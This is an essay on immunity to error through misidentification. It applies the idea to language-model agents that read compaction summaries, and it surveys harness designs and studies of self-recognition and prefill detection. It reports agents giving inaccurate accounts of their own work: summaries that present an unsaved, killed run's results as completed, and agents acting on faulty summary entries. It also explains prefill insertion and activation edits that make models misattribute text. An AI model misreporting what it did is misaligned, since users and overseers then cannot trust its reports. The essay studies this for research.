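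It is less clear that her case meets Shoemaker's stricter definition, which requires her judgment to be false *only* because she has mistaken her sister for herself. If she seems to remember a pain in her elbow that she never felt, and has forgotten skating home, she is wrong about more than who fell. A quarrel about raincoats, also in the collection, comes closer to meeting the definition. One twin insisted that she had worn the yellow coat and her sister the blue one, and there is very little else in that memory for her to get wrong.

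Evans would say that the first twin, like Jane, has an illusion about her own past. His argument depends on people not retreating from "I did it" to "Somebody did it", but twins seem to make this retreat. When her sister would not back down, the first twin said "I guess we get confused" rather than suggesting that she had dreamed the fall. This is not a clean use of the survival test, because the sister was insisting that the accident had happened.

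Suppose instead that their mother takes the first twin aside and says only "You never hurt yourself on those skates", without saying that anyone did. The daughter could still reasonably think "Then it must have been my sister", because she remembers the tennis court, the broken wheel and someone crying. Evans could object that she is now relying on her knowledge that her sister was with her. But that knowledge comes from the same memory, and people do not usually reject a whole memory when they have to correct one detail of it.

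If this is right, the twins are a problem for Shoemaker as well as Evans, since both accepted that people do not in fact make this kind of mistake. Shoemaker thought the mistake would require a branching causal route, but in the twin's case the information never leaves her own head. She remembers what she has seen other people do as well as what she did herself, and she can confuse the two.

Shoemaker could answer that he never claimed immunity for such judgments. The first twin learned about the fall by watching it, so she could not have made the immune judgment "I am falling" at the time. This answer protects his claim but makes it less useful to the person remembering. Her judgment has de facto immunity only if the information behind it came from her own fall, and she may not be able to tell from the memory whether it did.

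Nobody knows how often this happens. Sheen and colleagues say such mistakes may be rare except among twins, or common but rarely discovered. Most people have lost touch with the children they played with, so no one can contradict them.

### Other people's stories

A person can also come to remember something she only heard about. The neurologist Oliver Sacks, whom Roache quotes, was sure he had seen a bomb fall near his family's house during the Second World War. He could picture his father with a pump and his brothers with buckets of water. After he described this in print, his brother Michael told him that the two of them had been away at school, and that an older brother had written them a vivid letter about the bomb.

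Sacks's judgment "I saw the bomb" was false, because his brother had seen it and he had not. But Sacks built the scene from a letter he had read, not from a memory that carried over his brother's experience. He is like a woman who reads "Walked to the harbour" in her sister's diary, forgets the diary, and is left with a picture of the harbour. If a belief still rests on the reasons for which a person first formed it, his belief about the bomb still rested on the letter, and judgments based on letters are not immune to error through misidentification.

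In a survey that Alan Brown and colleagues published in 2015, most students admitted to telling other people's experiences as their own or using details from them to improve a story. A student who knows that the story is someone else's hasn't misidentified anyone, so the survey is weaker evidence against immunity than the twin studies. It does suggest that a mistake could begin this way, if a student tells a friend's story in the first person for years and then forgets that it was the friend's.

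### The reply that these are not memories

A defender of immunity may say that these people only seem to remember what they claim to. The first twin can't remember falling, because she didn't fall, and Sacks can't remember a bomb that he never saw. The immunity belongs to judgments based on memory, so judgments based on false memories do not count against it.

If this means only that the word "remember" implies truth, the reply rules out every kind of error, and there is no reason to single out misidentification. Nobody could remember locking the front door unless she had locked it, so no judgment based on remembering could be false. The reply would also rule out error in judgments about other people, since nobody could remember *that John shouted* unless he did, and Shoemaker's contrast between "I shouted" and "John shouted" would disappear.

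Shoemaker avoided this by asking what a man could still get wrong if he remembered the whole scene accurately. To apply his question to the twins, we would have to decide whether the first twin's memory of the scene is accurate and she is wrong about her part in it, or whether the memory itself is wrong about her part. Fernández's definition gives the second answer, and James's complaint about that definition applies here too.

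A better reply uses the causal theory of memory, which holds that a person remembers an event only if she experienced it and a trace of that experience led to her present state. This is a claim about how memory works, and people accept it for reasons unrelated to immunity. It rules out the apparent memories of Sacks, who was miles away, and of the student who has come to believe her friend's story. So the reply does not always make the immunity true by definition, and it rules out many borrowed memories as counterexamples.

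This defence doesn't answer the case of the twin who watched her sister fall and now remembers the fall as her own. She experienced the accident and retains a trace of it. The defender could say that she remembers *a* fall and only imagined that it was hers, so the mistake comes from imagination. But people also fill in their accurate memories, and they can't tell which parts they actually remember. The defender therefore needs a way to tell whether the "I" in a memory came from memory or imagination without relying on whether the "I" is correct. If the only sign that the "I" came from imagination is that it picks out the wrong person, the immunity is true by definition after all.

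Klein thinks that the mind first retrieves a scene and then adds the feeling that it was one's own. If so, the mind adds the "I" to accurate memories as well as to mistaken ones. R.B.'s mind would have failed to add it, and the mistaken twin's mind might have added it to the wrong scene. There is no evidence yet that the two cases involve the same mechanism. But a defender of immunity who accepts Klein's account of R.B. can hardly blame the twin's mistake on imagination merely because the feeling of ownership didn't come from the remembered scene.

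James, writing in Estudios de Filosofía, thinks philosophers should have expected such mistakes. People rebuild their memories repeatedly and get times, places and faces wrong, so it would be strange if they never got the person wrong. A follower of Evans may still say, perhaps correctly, that the mistaken twin and her sister have different grounds, because only one of them is remembering her own fall. But neither sister can use this difference to settle the quarrel, because as far as either can tell, their grounds are the same.

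## What an agent reads after its history is summarised

The twins who quarrelled about the skating accident each had a memory of her own to consult. A language-model agent may have only a summary that its harness has substituted for the older history, a step developers call compaction. To judge whether an agent could mistake somebody else's work for its own, we need to know who writes the summary, what the agent learns about the writer, and which role label the summary carries. A role label marks a message as coming from the user, the system or the assistant (the model itself).

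### How compaction works

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) gives a reason besides the limit of the context window for shortening an agent's history: a model reasons worse as the text it reads gets longer.

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Compaction*, a guide for developers, gave 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words) as the default trigger for compaction. Other harnesses use a share of the context window, such as the 90 per cent in Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*. A later guide, Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, recommends that the developer's own program decide when to ask for a summary. The program could ask for one whenever the agent finishes a piece of work, for example.

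Next, a model receives the history with an instruction to summarise it. The summary then replaces the older text. Anthropic's server, for example, ignores everything before the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* points out that information the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model in the rest of the session. Some harnesses keep the last few messages word for word. The full history may also survive in a file, but the model doesn't read it unless it opens that file.

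In *Automatic context compaction*, Navid (2025) prints the summaries from a small example in which an agent works through five customer-support tickets. For each ticket, the agent classifies the complaint, searches the help articles, sets a priority, chooses a team, drafts a reply and marks the ticket complete. Navid's program requests a summary whenever the model's input exceeds 5,000 tokens, a threshold set very low for the demonstration. This happens twice, and each time the program replaces all the messages with the summary.

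The first summary covers two finished tickets. Most of its entries have no grammatical subject, as in "Marked complete", but one sentence contains the words "I searched the nearest available category". The second summary covers four finished tickets. It omits that sentence, and none of its entries for those tickets contains "I".

In its final report, the agent tells the user that the subject line of the second ticket didn't match the customer's description, and adds "I went by the description". By then, its only source for that ticket was the second summary. The entry records the mismatch and how the ticket was classified, but not who did the work. The agent supplied the "I" itself, like a woman who reads "Walked to the harbour" in a diary and judges "I walked to the harbour".

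The agent's claim was true, because one agent had handled all five tickets. But the agent would have read the same entry if the program had given it a summary of another agent's work.

### "You" and "another language model"

Anthropic's default prompt in May 2026 begins "You have written a partial transcript for the initial task above". In it, Anthropic asks for a summary that will allow "you" to continue in a future context, where the summary will replace the history. "You" therefore refers to the model that did the work, the model that summarises it and the model that will read the summary. Developers can replace this prompt with their own. In a second example, a simple chat program, Navid asks for a summary that will help "you (or another instance of yourself)". An instance is one running copy of a model, so this prompt allows for a different copy to take over, but still calls that copy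 "yourself".

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has two methods of compaction, one of which presents the summary as a handoff from one model to another. *Codex Compression (Compaction)* (sam-saffron-jarvis, 2026) quotes the wording from the program's public source code. This is an outsider's reading of the code as it stood in March 2026, and OpenAI may have changed it since. Codex prompts the model to write a "handoff summary for another LLM [large language model] that will resume the task". The harness then adds a preface, which begins "Another language model started to solve this problem" and includes a request to build on that model's work and avoid repeating it. *Codex CLI Context Management Research*, a separate outside reading, also describes the prompt and preface.

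According to sam-saffron-jarvis, Codex normally sends this prompt to the model that has been doing the work, and the same model then continues from the summary. If "another language model" means a different trained model, the preface is normally false. It would be true if different runs of the same model counted as different language models, but then each of the assistant's replies in an ordinary conversation would also come from another language model, because a harness calls the model afresh for every reply.

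An earlier Codex prompt made the separation differently. *SUMMARY.md*, which aibrahim-oai (2025) added to the program in July 2025, gave the model the role of a "summarization assistant" and described the history as a conversation between a user and "a coding-focused AI (Codex)". A model that had done the work itself would therefore have had to describe it as the work of a third party.

A model reads the prompt when it writes a summary, and the preface when it later reads one. Anthropic's "you" may encourage the writer to use "I", but Navid's example shows that a summary can leave out the subject. The Codex preface explicitly attributes the summary to somebody else, however the summary is worded.

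Some harnesses add a notice for a different purpose, to limit what a summary can make the agent do. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reports that Hermes, an agent program from Nous Research, prompts its model to treat every summary as "background reference, NOT as active instructions". The notice does not specify whose work the summary describes.

### Which label the summary carries

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that every item in the first prompt to an OpenAI model has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. System messages have the most weight, followed by developer, user and assistant messages. The roles also distinguish what the user wrote from what the model wrote, so whoever designs a harness has to decide which role a summary should have.

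Anthropic's threshold method returns the summary at the start of the assistant's reply, and the summary keeps the assistant label when the developer's program sends it back to the server. The local method in Codex stores the summary as a user message, which groups it with the user's words, with a preface that attributes it to a model other than the one reading it.

Codex also keeps up to 20,000 tokens of the user's most recent messages and puts them before the summary. It doesn't keep the assistant's replies. After compaction, the agent can therefore still read the user's requests in the user's own words, but it can learn what it did about them only from the summary.

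At the next compaction, Codex collects the user's messages again and has to separate them from the old summary, which has the same label. sam-saffron-jarvis found that Codex recognises old summaries by their preface and leaves them out. Anything in an old summary then survives only if the model copied it into the new one.

The wording and the label can also conflict. Navid's chat program asks the model to write for "yourself" and then stores the result as a user message. Experiments are needed to show how much a label alone influences what a model takes to be its own work. Developers also don't see exactly what the model reads, because the server turns the labelled items into the final prompt, as Bolin says of OpenAI's service.

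The table compares four of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who normally writes the summary | How the wording describes writer and reader | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threshold method, May 2026 | The model that did the work | The prompt calls both "you" | Assistant |
| Navid's chat program | The model that did the work | The prompt calls the reader "you (or another instance of yourself)" | User |
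| Codex, local method | The model that did the work, or the previous model after some switches | The preface calls the writer "another language model" | User |
| Codex, OpenAI's own service | The model that did the work | Hidden by encryption | A special type of item |

### Summaries that people cannot read

Only some of the models that Codex can run receive the preface about another language model. On sam-saffron-jarvis's reading, Codex used the local method for models from other providers. When OpenAI provided the model, Codex sent the history to OpenAI's server, which returned a shorter list of items to replace it.

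OpenAI's *Compaction* describes the main item in this list as encrypted and "not intended to be human-interpretable". It carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" in fewer tokens. The list can also contain messages from the old history, so the model may still read some of its earlier replies. A developer can request the compacted list directly or let the server produce the item when the history passes a set length. In both cases, the developer's program has to pass on the unreadable item.

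Bolin says that the item "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation", but he does not explain what that means. The item might contain an ordinary summary that OpenAI has encrypted, or "latent" could suggest something closer to the model's internal processing than to prose. In the second case, the comparison with a diary would fit less well, because the agent would not be reading a description of its past.

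To test a judgment for immunity, we need to know what it is based on, and here an outsider can't tell. We don't know whether the item contains "I", "the assistant" or no subject, or whether anything in it identifies the model that did the work. If an agent writes "I fixed the login page" in its final report, we can't check whether the "I" was already in the item or the model added it, though we can check this with Navid's tickets.

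### When a different model writes

Agents usually summarise their own history, and so far developers have little evidence that another method would work better. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compared five methods of compaction on three sets of long tasks, using four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of the methods consistently beat the default of self-summarisation. Saving the full history to a file that the agent could consult did not consistently help either.

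Several harnesses nevertheless let a developer choose another summariser. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's program for testing models, the model under test writes the summaries by default, but an example in UK AISI's *Compaction* uses a small model, gpt-5-mini, instead. OpenClaw (2026), the documentation for another agent program, recommends a separate summariser for users whose main model is small or runs on their own computer and who want a more capable one to write the summaries.

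A developer can have a different model write the summaries by changing one setting. Unless the harness adds a note about the change, the agent reads the summary in the same place and under the same label as before. In Codex, the preface attributes the summary to another model even when the agent's own model wrote it. An agent therefore can't rely on the wording around a summary to identify who wrote it.

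A summariser can also pick out information that the agent missed. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), different models summarise the same unfinished job, and a model then continues from each summary. In one job, an agent had searched for 145 rounds and considered about fifty critics without finding a candidate. Two search results, in rounds 3 and 22, pointed to the answer, but the agent had not opened either. GPT-5.6 Sol included both in its summary and marked the connection as unconfirmed. The model that continued from this summary confirmed the answer in three actions.

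Most of the other summaries left these two results out, but eleven of the twelve still led mostly to success, because they gave the next model an orderly list of candidates. So a good summary does more than shorten the record. If an agent reads GPT-5.6 Sol's summary and reports "I noticed two promising results early on", it may be claiming an insight that nobody had until the summariser reviewed the history.

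The writer can also change in the middle of a conversation. According to sam-saffron-jarvis, if a Codex user switches to a model with a smaller context window that can't fit the history, Codex has the *previous* model write the summary before the new one takes over. If this happens on the local path, the preface is true on any reading, since the agent is continuing another model's work. But the preface is worded the same when the agent's own model wrote the summary, so it doesn't help the agent tell the two cases apart. Codex can also add a separate developer message about the switch, which is better evidence of a change than the preface.

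### The results of a killed process

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a mistake that passed from one model to another through a summary. On 11 July 2026, a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had Claude Opus 4.7 run a program that sent a series of queries to an outside service. The first two queries, A1 and A2, seemed to succeed, and their results appeared on the screen. But the program ran for too long, and the system killed it before it could save the results.

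The summary of this session recorded A1 and A2 as completed, with specific results. A new session, using an older version of the model, Opus 4.6, started from that summary and treated both results as confirmed. A separate chat session in which the user mentioned the results also treated them as confirmed. Someone later checked the output file and found eleven failed attempts and no successful ones. It is unclear when those failures were recorded, since the system killed the program before it saved its results.

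The paper's title says that such tools "fabricate" results, which is a little strong here because the results of A1 and A2 had appeared on the screen. The summary wrongly presented them as finished work and left out the exit code 143, which would have shown a reader that something had stopped the program from outside.

This was an error about what had happened. Suppose the Opus 4.6 session had told its user "I completed query A1", where completing a query includes saving its result. That claim would have been false because nobody had completed the query. "I" may also have been the wrong word, since Opus 4.7 had run the program, but replacing it with "Opus 4.7" would not have made the claim true. In a case of misidentification, the claim becomes true once we name the right person, as when the woman in the café learns that the stranger in the yellow raincoat waved.

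The evidence comes from one user and one main incident. The paper lists three more failures from the same two days and calls them structurally identical, but as described they don't depend on summaries. In one, a database process had been failing silently for twenty days, but no error had appeared in the model's context, so the model reported that the process was working.

Other work suggests that faulty summaries are a wider problem. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in a summary. According to the paper, this happens because an agent can't tell which entries record something that happened in its environment and which the summariser only inferred.

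*Slipstream* (2026) gives an example of an agent that had edited one file and was supposed to leave a second alone. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove a function everywhere, and the agent broke the code by following it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) warns that when summaries drop a user's restrictions, an agent may do what the user has forbidden. These are also errors about what someone did or asked for, and they would remain errors even if everyone involved agreed about who had done the work.

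*Prune the Summary, Not the History* proposes that a model check each entry in a summary against evidence from the environment and remove any entry that the evidence doesn't support. This might have caught the unsaved results if the evidence had included the output file. It would be less useful against misidentification. The earlier entry "deleted the old login page" would pass even if the user had deleted the page, because the page is gone, unless the check also covered who deleted it. The agent may then claim the deletion as its own.

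## Whether language models can tell their own text from other text

An agent that reads a summary might try to tell from the text whether it wrote the summary. It could recognise the style or content, as a woman who finds an unsigned letter may recognise her own handwriting. Or it could rely on the role label, as she might rely on the name on the back of the envelope.

Style and label usually agree, because a harness normally puts the assistant label on what the model has written. But a program can put any text under that label, and the local method in Codex stores the model's own summary as a user message. *RECAP* (2026), which trains agents to work across compactions, also uses a user message for the summary, which its prompt calls a "handoff summary for another agent". A model would fail to recognize these summaries as its own if it relied only on labels. If it relied only on style, it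 would treat them as its own, along with any other summaries that sounded like its writing.

### The same words under three labels

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, studied the effect of changing a message's label while keeping its text the same. They prepared 150 short descriptions, such as one of a ledger page with three entries, without "I", "you" or any instructions. They put each description into a conversation three times, once as an assistant message, once as a user message and once as a system message. Only the label and any formatting that a model's developer attaches to it changed. They tested 25 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so they could examine the models' internal workings.

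A model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers. Li and colleagues measured how far apart these representations were when the same description had different labels. If D_AU is the distance between the assistant and user versions, D_AS the distance between the assistant and system versions, and D_US the distance between the user and system versions, the ratio for the assistant label is:

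R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2)

A small R_A means that the user and system versions are close together and the assistant version is far from both. Li and colleagues computed the same ratio for the other two labels. A layer passed if R_A was the smallest of the three for at least 80 per cent of the 75 descriptions held out for testing. Thirteen models had a passing layer beyond the first third of their depth. Li and colleagues call this internal mark a "self-index".

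The mark also affects a model's predictions of what comes next. If the last-layer representations of a text under two labels differ by a small amount δ, the predictions should diverge by about ½δᵀFδ, where F measures how sensitive the predictions are to changes in the representation. Doubling the difference should therefore quadruple the divergence. Li and colleagues divided the divergence between the assistant and external versions by the divergence between the user and system versions, and expected the result to be about 1/R_A². The order of the 25 models was nearly the same by measured value as by expected value, with a correlation of 0.94.

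They then asked each model who had written the description, with "You (the AI assistant)", the user and the system as the possible answers. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with probability 0.77 when the description had the assistant label, and at most 0.07 when it had another. A model counted as recognising its own messages if the gap between these two probabilities was at least 0.10. Seven models met this standard, some easily and some narrowly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered "you" for 97 per cent of the assistant-labelled descriptions and none of the others, while LG's EXAONE-4.0.1-32B did so for 17 per cent, against at most 5 per cent of the others.

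All seven models that recognised their messages were among the 13 with the mark. The other six with the mark did not, and twelve models had no mark and did not recognise their messages. If the mark and the recognition were unrelated, the probability of all seven falling among the 13 would be 0.004. This calculation treats the models as independent, although several come from the same developer. However, the pattern held when the researchers changed the 80 per cent threshold or put a user's request before the description.

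Neither the mark nor the recognition correlated with the models' published scores on difficult science questions. Qwen3.6-27B has the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but lacks the mark, so the difference must come from training. Li and colleagues suspect the cause is training in which a model works inside a harness and has to keep its own records separate from everything else, but they have not tested this.

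### Changing the mark without changing the label

A correlation between the mark and the answer "you" does not prove that the model uses the mark to answer, so Li and colleagues tested this by editing the mark. At each layer, they identified the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a description differed most. In the edit they call removal, they gave an assistant-labelled description the values it would have had along these directions under the user label. In the reverse edit, installation, they gave a user's message the values of an assistant message. Both edits left the words and the label unchanged.

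They made these edits in six models and tested one of them both with and without reasoning before its answer. Removal cut the rate of "you" to 0.07 or less in every case. Installation made every model claim user messages more often, though one increase was slight. Editing eight random directions had much less effect. The edited models could still report the last number in the description and multiply two-digit numbers, so the edits had not simply damaged them.

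The answer "You (the AI assistant)" shares a word with the label, so a model might give it just by matching that word. Li and colleagues also devised a game that never asks who wrote anything. A setter thinks of a secret number and a guesser tries to find it. In one message, the writer announces that they are the setter. The model should act as the setter and say "Go ahead" if this message has the assistant label, and guess a number if it has the user label.

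The table shows how the edits affected both tasks. The game columns give the percentage-point change in how often the model acted as the setter. Where a cell has two figures, they come from two wordings of the rules. The rates of "you" differ slightly from those above because they come from only half of the descriptions.

| Model | "You" for assistant / user text before editing | Share of this gap that installation closed | Game: effect of removal | Game: effect of installation |
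|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, answering at once | 0.80 / 0.04 | 65% | 0, 0 | +5, +25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning first | 0.97 / 0.00 | 71% | −41, −4 | 0, 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 / 0.00 | 60% | −53, −36 | +56, +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.99 / 0.00 | 52% | −100 | +20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.38 / 0.00 | 9% | −8, 0 | +52, +66 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 0.41 / 0.09 | 126% | Not run | Not run |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 0.24 / 0.05 | 103% | Not run | Not run |

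No edit changed a model's play in the wrong direction, and each model that played the game responded to at least one edit, which is good evidence that the mark affects more than the answer to one question. But the effects are very uneven. When Qwen3.8-27B answered at once, removing the mark stopped it from claiming assistant-labelled text as its own but did not change its role in any game, so it must have determined its role some other way. The researchers did not run the edits on MiMo and EXAONE because both acted as the setter almost regardless of who had made the announcement.

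Installation is a little like the surgery in the philosophers' examples. A person whose nerves run to someone else's leg has the feeling that normally comes from her own leg, and the edited model has the internal state that normally comes from the assistant label, even though the actual label is "user". Both errors are possible because an internal state that usually indicates the right source can have another cause.

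A model may also be responding to more than the word "assistant". Qwen3.8-27B's chat template, which turns labelled messages into a single text, puts an empty reasoning block before an earlier assistant message. When Li and colleagues left out this block, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. The model did better if it could reason first, but still claimed only 63 per cent of its messages. The gpt-oss models depended much less on such additions. A small change in how a harness formats old messages might therefore change which messages some models claim.

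### What a label leaves out

Li and colleagues state that the text under the assistant label "need not have been generated by the model". They had prepared all the descriptions in advance, so when Qwen3.8-27B answered "you", it was right about the label even though it had not written the text.

They defend this design by pointing out that a deployed model's context is its record of what it wrote. It also seems fair to read "Who wrote the message?" as a question about roles in the conversation, in which case "you" is the correct answer. But the study measures how a model responds to a label, so it cannot show that the model knows which words it produced. If a harness mistakenly put a user's message under the assistant label, a model that relied on the label would claim to have written the message. After a correction, the model could still know from the conversation that somebody had written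 it. By the survival test, the judgment "I wrote that" is therefore open to misidentification when it is based on a role label.

The study's questions were also about the message immediately before them, whereas an agent may need to know where something came from many turns earlier. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested six versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models with pairs of words. For some pairs, the user supplied both words and the model had to copy the second, while for others the model chose the second word.

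When the researchers asked immediately where the second word had come from, the models correctly identified every word they had chosen. When the researchers asked after a whole block of pairs, without giving feedback on the answers, the models correctly attributed 76 per cent of the user's words but only 38 per cent of their own. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. The models tended to attribute words to the user, including many they had chosen themselves.

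The models could not answer this question from labels alone, because they had copied the user's words into their own replies. They had to find the turn in which a word first appeared. An agent faces the same difficulty when it repeats a user's suggestion in its notes and later has to say whose idea it was. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at this.

### Recognising text by its style

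Other researchers have removed the labels and tested whether a model can pick out its own writing. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues had models write summaries and then try to recognise them. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), several models could do this without special training, including the small Llama2-7b-chat. Also in 2024, however, Tim Davidson and colleagues had models write questions to help them identify their own answers, and found no consistent self-recognition. The models tended to choose whichever answer seemed best, which looks like self-recognition whenever that answer is the model's own.

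*Know Thyself?* (2025) also had mostly negative results. When asked whether they had written a given text, most models scored below a baseline of 90 per cent. A model could presumably have reached this baseline by always answering "no", since only one of the ten models could have written each text. Most models rarely answered "yes". When asked which of the ten had written a text, they did little better than chance.

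The studies may disagree partly because a text can resemble a model's writing even if the model didn't write it. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct one-sentence summaries of news articles and measured the probability with which it claimed to have written them. The probability was 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries, about the same for summaries by its base model (the version of Llama before it was trained to be an assistant), and near zero for human ones.

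G. also had the same assistant model write summaries in the manner of different characters, then asked it in its normal manner whether it had written them. It claimed the summaries it had written as a librarian with probability 0.89, but those it had written as a pirate with probability 0.05. When it judged in character, it claimed the dragon's summaries with probability 0.97 while playing the pirate, but the pirate's with probability 0.30 while playing the dragon.

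G. suggests that the model claims a text if it seems like "something I could have produced". This is useful evidence about who wrote the text, but it is the same kind of evidence as the footprints in the desert, which a man takes for his own because they are the right size. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of what models know about themselves, calls this ability "amnesic authorship attribution", because it relies on statistical regularities in the text instead of recall. A model that judges "I wrote this" on this basis can be wrong because another model with a similar style wrote the text.

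A model's uncertainty while reading a text can depend on both the text's style and its label. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how uncertain models were about the next token while reading different texts. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read its own answers to 20 questions and four other models' answers to the same questions, presented as assistant messages, as user messages and without labels. It was least uncertain when reading its own answers in all three formats, and the assistant label reduced its uncertainty further. Its base model showed neither effect clearly.

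One possible explanation is that Llama's answers are just easier to predict. To test this, G. and Lindsey had five models read one another's answers. Each model was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's.

They also examined published versions of OLMo-3-32B from several stages of its training. The base model did not treat its own text differently from other models' text. After training on example conversations, the model was less uncertain about its own text, but only under the assistant label. After the next stage, in which it learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, the effect also appeared under the user label and without any label. Sensitivity to one's own style can therefore depend on a label at first and later become independent of it, at least in this model.

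This sensitivity is not yet a judgment about who wrote the text, because a model could be less uncertain when reading its own words without being able to report that they are its own. Similarly, a person may walk more confidently down a familiar street without noticing that she has been there before. G. and Lindsey found that explicit reports of authorship use a different mechanism, which they studied by inserting words into the model's reply.

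### Words that somebody else put in the reply

A prefill is text that a developer writes as the beginning of a model's reply, or as a whole earlier reply, and that the model continues as if it had written it. Because a prefill carries the assistant label, a model that classifies it as text it did not write must be using something besides the label.

Jack Lindsey, the second author of that study, had tested this at Anthropic in 2025 and describes the experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He gave Claude models a sentence and asked them to say the first word that came to mind. Instead of letting the model answer, he inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The models usually said it was an accident.

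A model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and working out what it would probably have said, or by using some trace of what it had been about to say. To test which, Lindsey repeated the experiment but added the internal pattern for "bread" while the model processed the sentence, before the inserted reply. Claude Opus 4.1 apologised less often, and sometimes said it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason. Adding the pattern for a different word, or adding the "bread" pattern only after the reply, did not have this effect. So the model's answer depends at least partly on its earlier internal state.

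G. and Lindsey found something similar with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked it to think of a food and explain why the food was interesting, but prefilled its answer with "Haggis is". They then asked it whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. In five sets of questions like this one, it correctly reported a prefill with probabilities between 0.56 and 0.99.

Next, they replaced the model's stored representations of the question with those of a question specifically about haggis, and left the visible text unchanged. The suspicion almost disappeared in four of the five sets and fell to 0.16 in the other. Conversely, when the model had freely chosen a food, they could make it report a prefill that did not exist by swapping in representations of a question about haggis. The replacement worked even after the answer was complete, which suggests that the model compares its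 answer with the stored question only when it has to give a verdict.

These experiments come closest to giving a model something like a memory of what it was going to say. The false reports resemble Jane's false memory of Venice, because the experimenters planted the state that produced them. But neither the model nor anyone else had meant to say "bread", so replacing "I" with another speaker in "I meant to say that" would not make the claim true. The mistake is therefore not misidentification. A model can also consult these traces only while the text they belong to is still in its context.

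Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested newer models on longer texts. They first found harmless choices, such as indie or blockbuster games, that a model made the same way in all seven versions of a question. They then inserted an argument for the other option and asked the model whether it had written all the assistant's words. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed 9 to 35 per cent of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned text it had written. With more helpful instructions, it noticed up to 95 per cent of the insertions in its reasoning.

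A model could resist an insertion without noticing it. Claude Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual preference while still identifying the inserted words as its own. When the researchers had another model reword the insertions, Anthropic's models noticed more of them but were not consistently more likely to return to their usual answer. Noticing an insertion therefore seems to depend largely on its style, while resisting it seems to depend largely on whether the model agrees with the content.

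Models identified their own text less reliably in records of agents at work. Wang and colleagues showed them attempts to repair software and asked whether they had written the assistant's messages. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful attempts than failed ones, much as the twins claimed every disputed achievement for themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 answered no for nearly every attempt, including most of its own successful ones. In some records, the testing program had accidentally added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for its answers, which changed substantially when the researchers removed the tags.

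The researchers also replaced single replies in ordinary conversations, so that every model judged the same material. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 14 models, rating a replaced reply as more suspicious than an original one about 80 per cent of the time. But when the researchers asked the models only to continue the conversation, they almost never remarked on a replaced reply, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. An agent could therefore build on words that are not its own as if they were, even though it would be able to tell the difference if asked.

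### Summaries as an untested case

No published study seems to have tested whether an agent can tell a compaction summary it wrote from one written by another model. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* could have tested this, because some of its agents continued from summaries by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of their own. But it measured how well the agents did their tasks and which rules the summaries left out. The smaller model's summaries lowered only some agents' scores. A lower score doesn't show whether the agent noticed a different writer, because the summary might just have lacked something important.

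*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) studies a mistake about who is speaking in a summary. In that study, a separate program that checks the agent's permissions, rather than the agent itself, mistakes the summary for the user's own words.

An agent's behaviour is hard to predict from the existing results. If the agent wrote the summary and the harness stored it as a user message, the style would be evidence that the agent wrote it, and the label would be evidence against that. Summaries are also often terse lists of finished steps, and a model may not recognise its own writing in that form, just as Llama did not recognise text it had written as a pirate. If a closely related model wrote the summary, the agent might claim it, as Llama claimed its base model's work. G. and Lindsey say that they did not test agents, whose contexts mix their own words with large amounts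 of text from files and tools.

Recognising who wrote a summary would also not be enough to establish who did the work. A model can write "I deleted the old login page" in its own style when another agent deleted the page. In the tests with Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent had done the work and a different model had described it. An agent that correctly recognised another model's style and concluded "So I didn't do this" would be wrong.

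A useful experiment would therefore separately vary who did the work, who wrote the summary and which label the summary carried. It would have to ask the agent about both the work and the writing. The researchers would also have to decide whether another running copy of the same model counts as the agent itself. When Hao and Ho (2026) asked untrained models about an identical copy in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, the models almost always denied that the copy was them.

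## Whether an agent keeps the immunity when it wrote the summary

Suppose an agent spends a morning moving a shop's customer records from an old database to a new one. It runs the migration tests, which check that every record has arrived intact, and two fail. Soon afterwards the history gets too long, so the harness replaces it with a summary written by the model. The summary contains the sentence "I ran the migration tests; two failed". In the afternoon the user asks whether anyone has tested the new database, and the agent answers "I ran the tests, and two failed".

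This is the simplest case, because the same model did the work, summarised it and then read the summary in one continuous thread. The agent's answer, "I ran the tests", is true. We want to know whether that answer, when based on the summary, could have been false merely because some other agent ran the tests.

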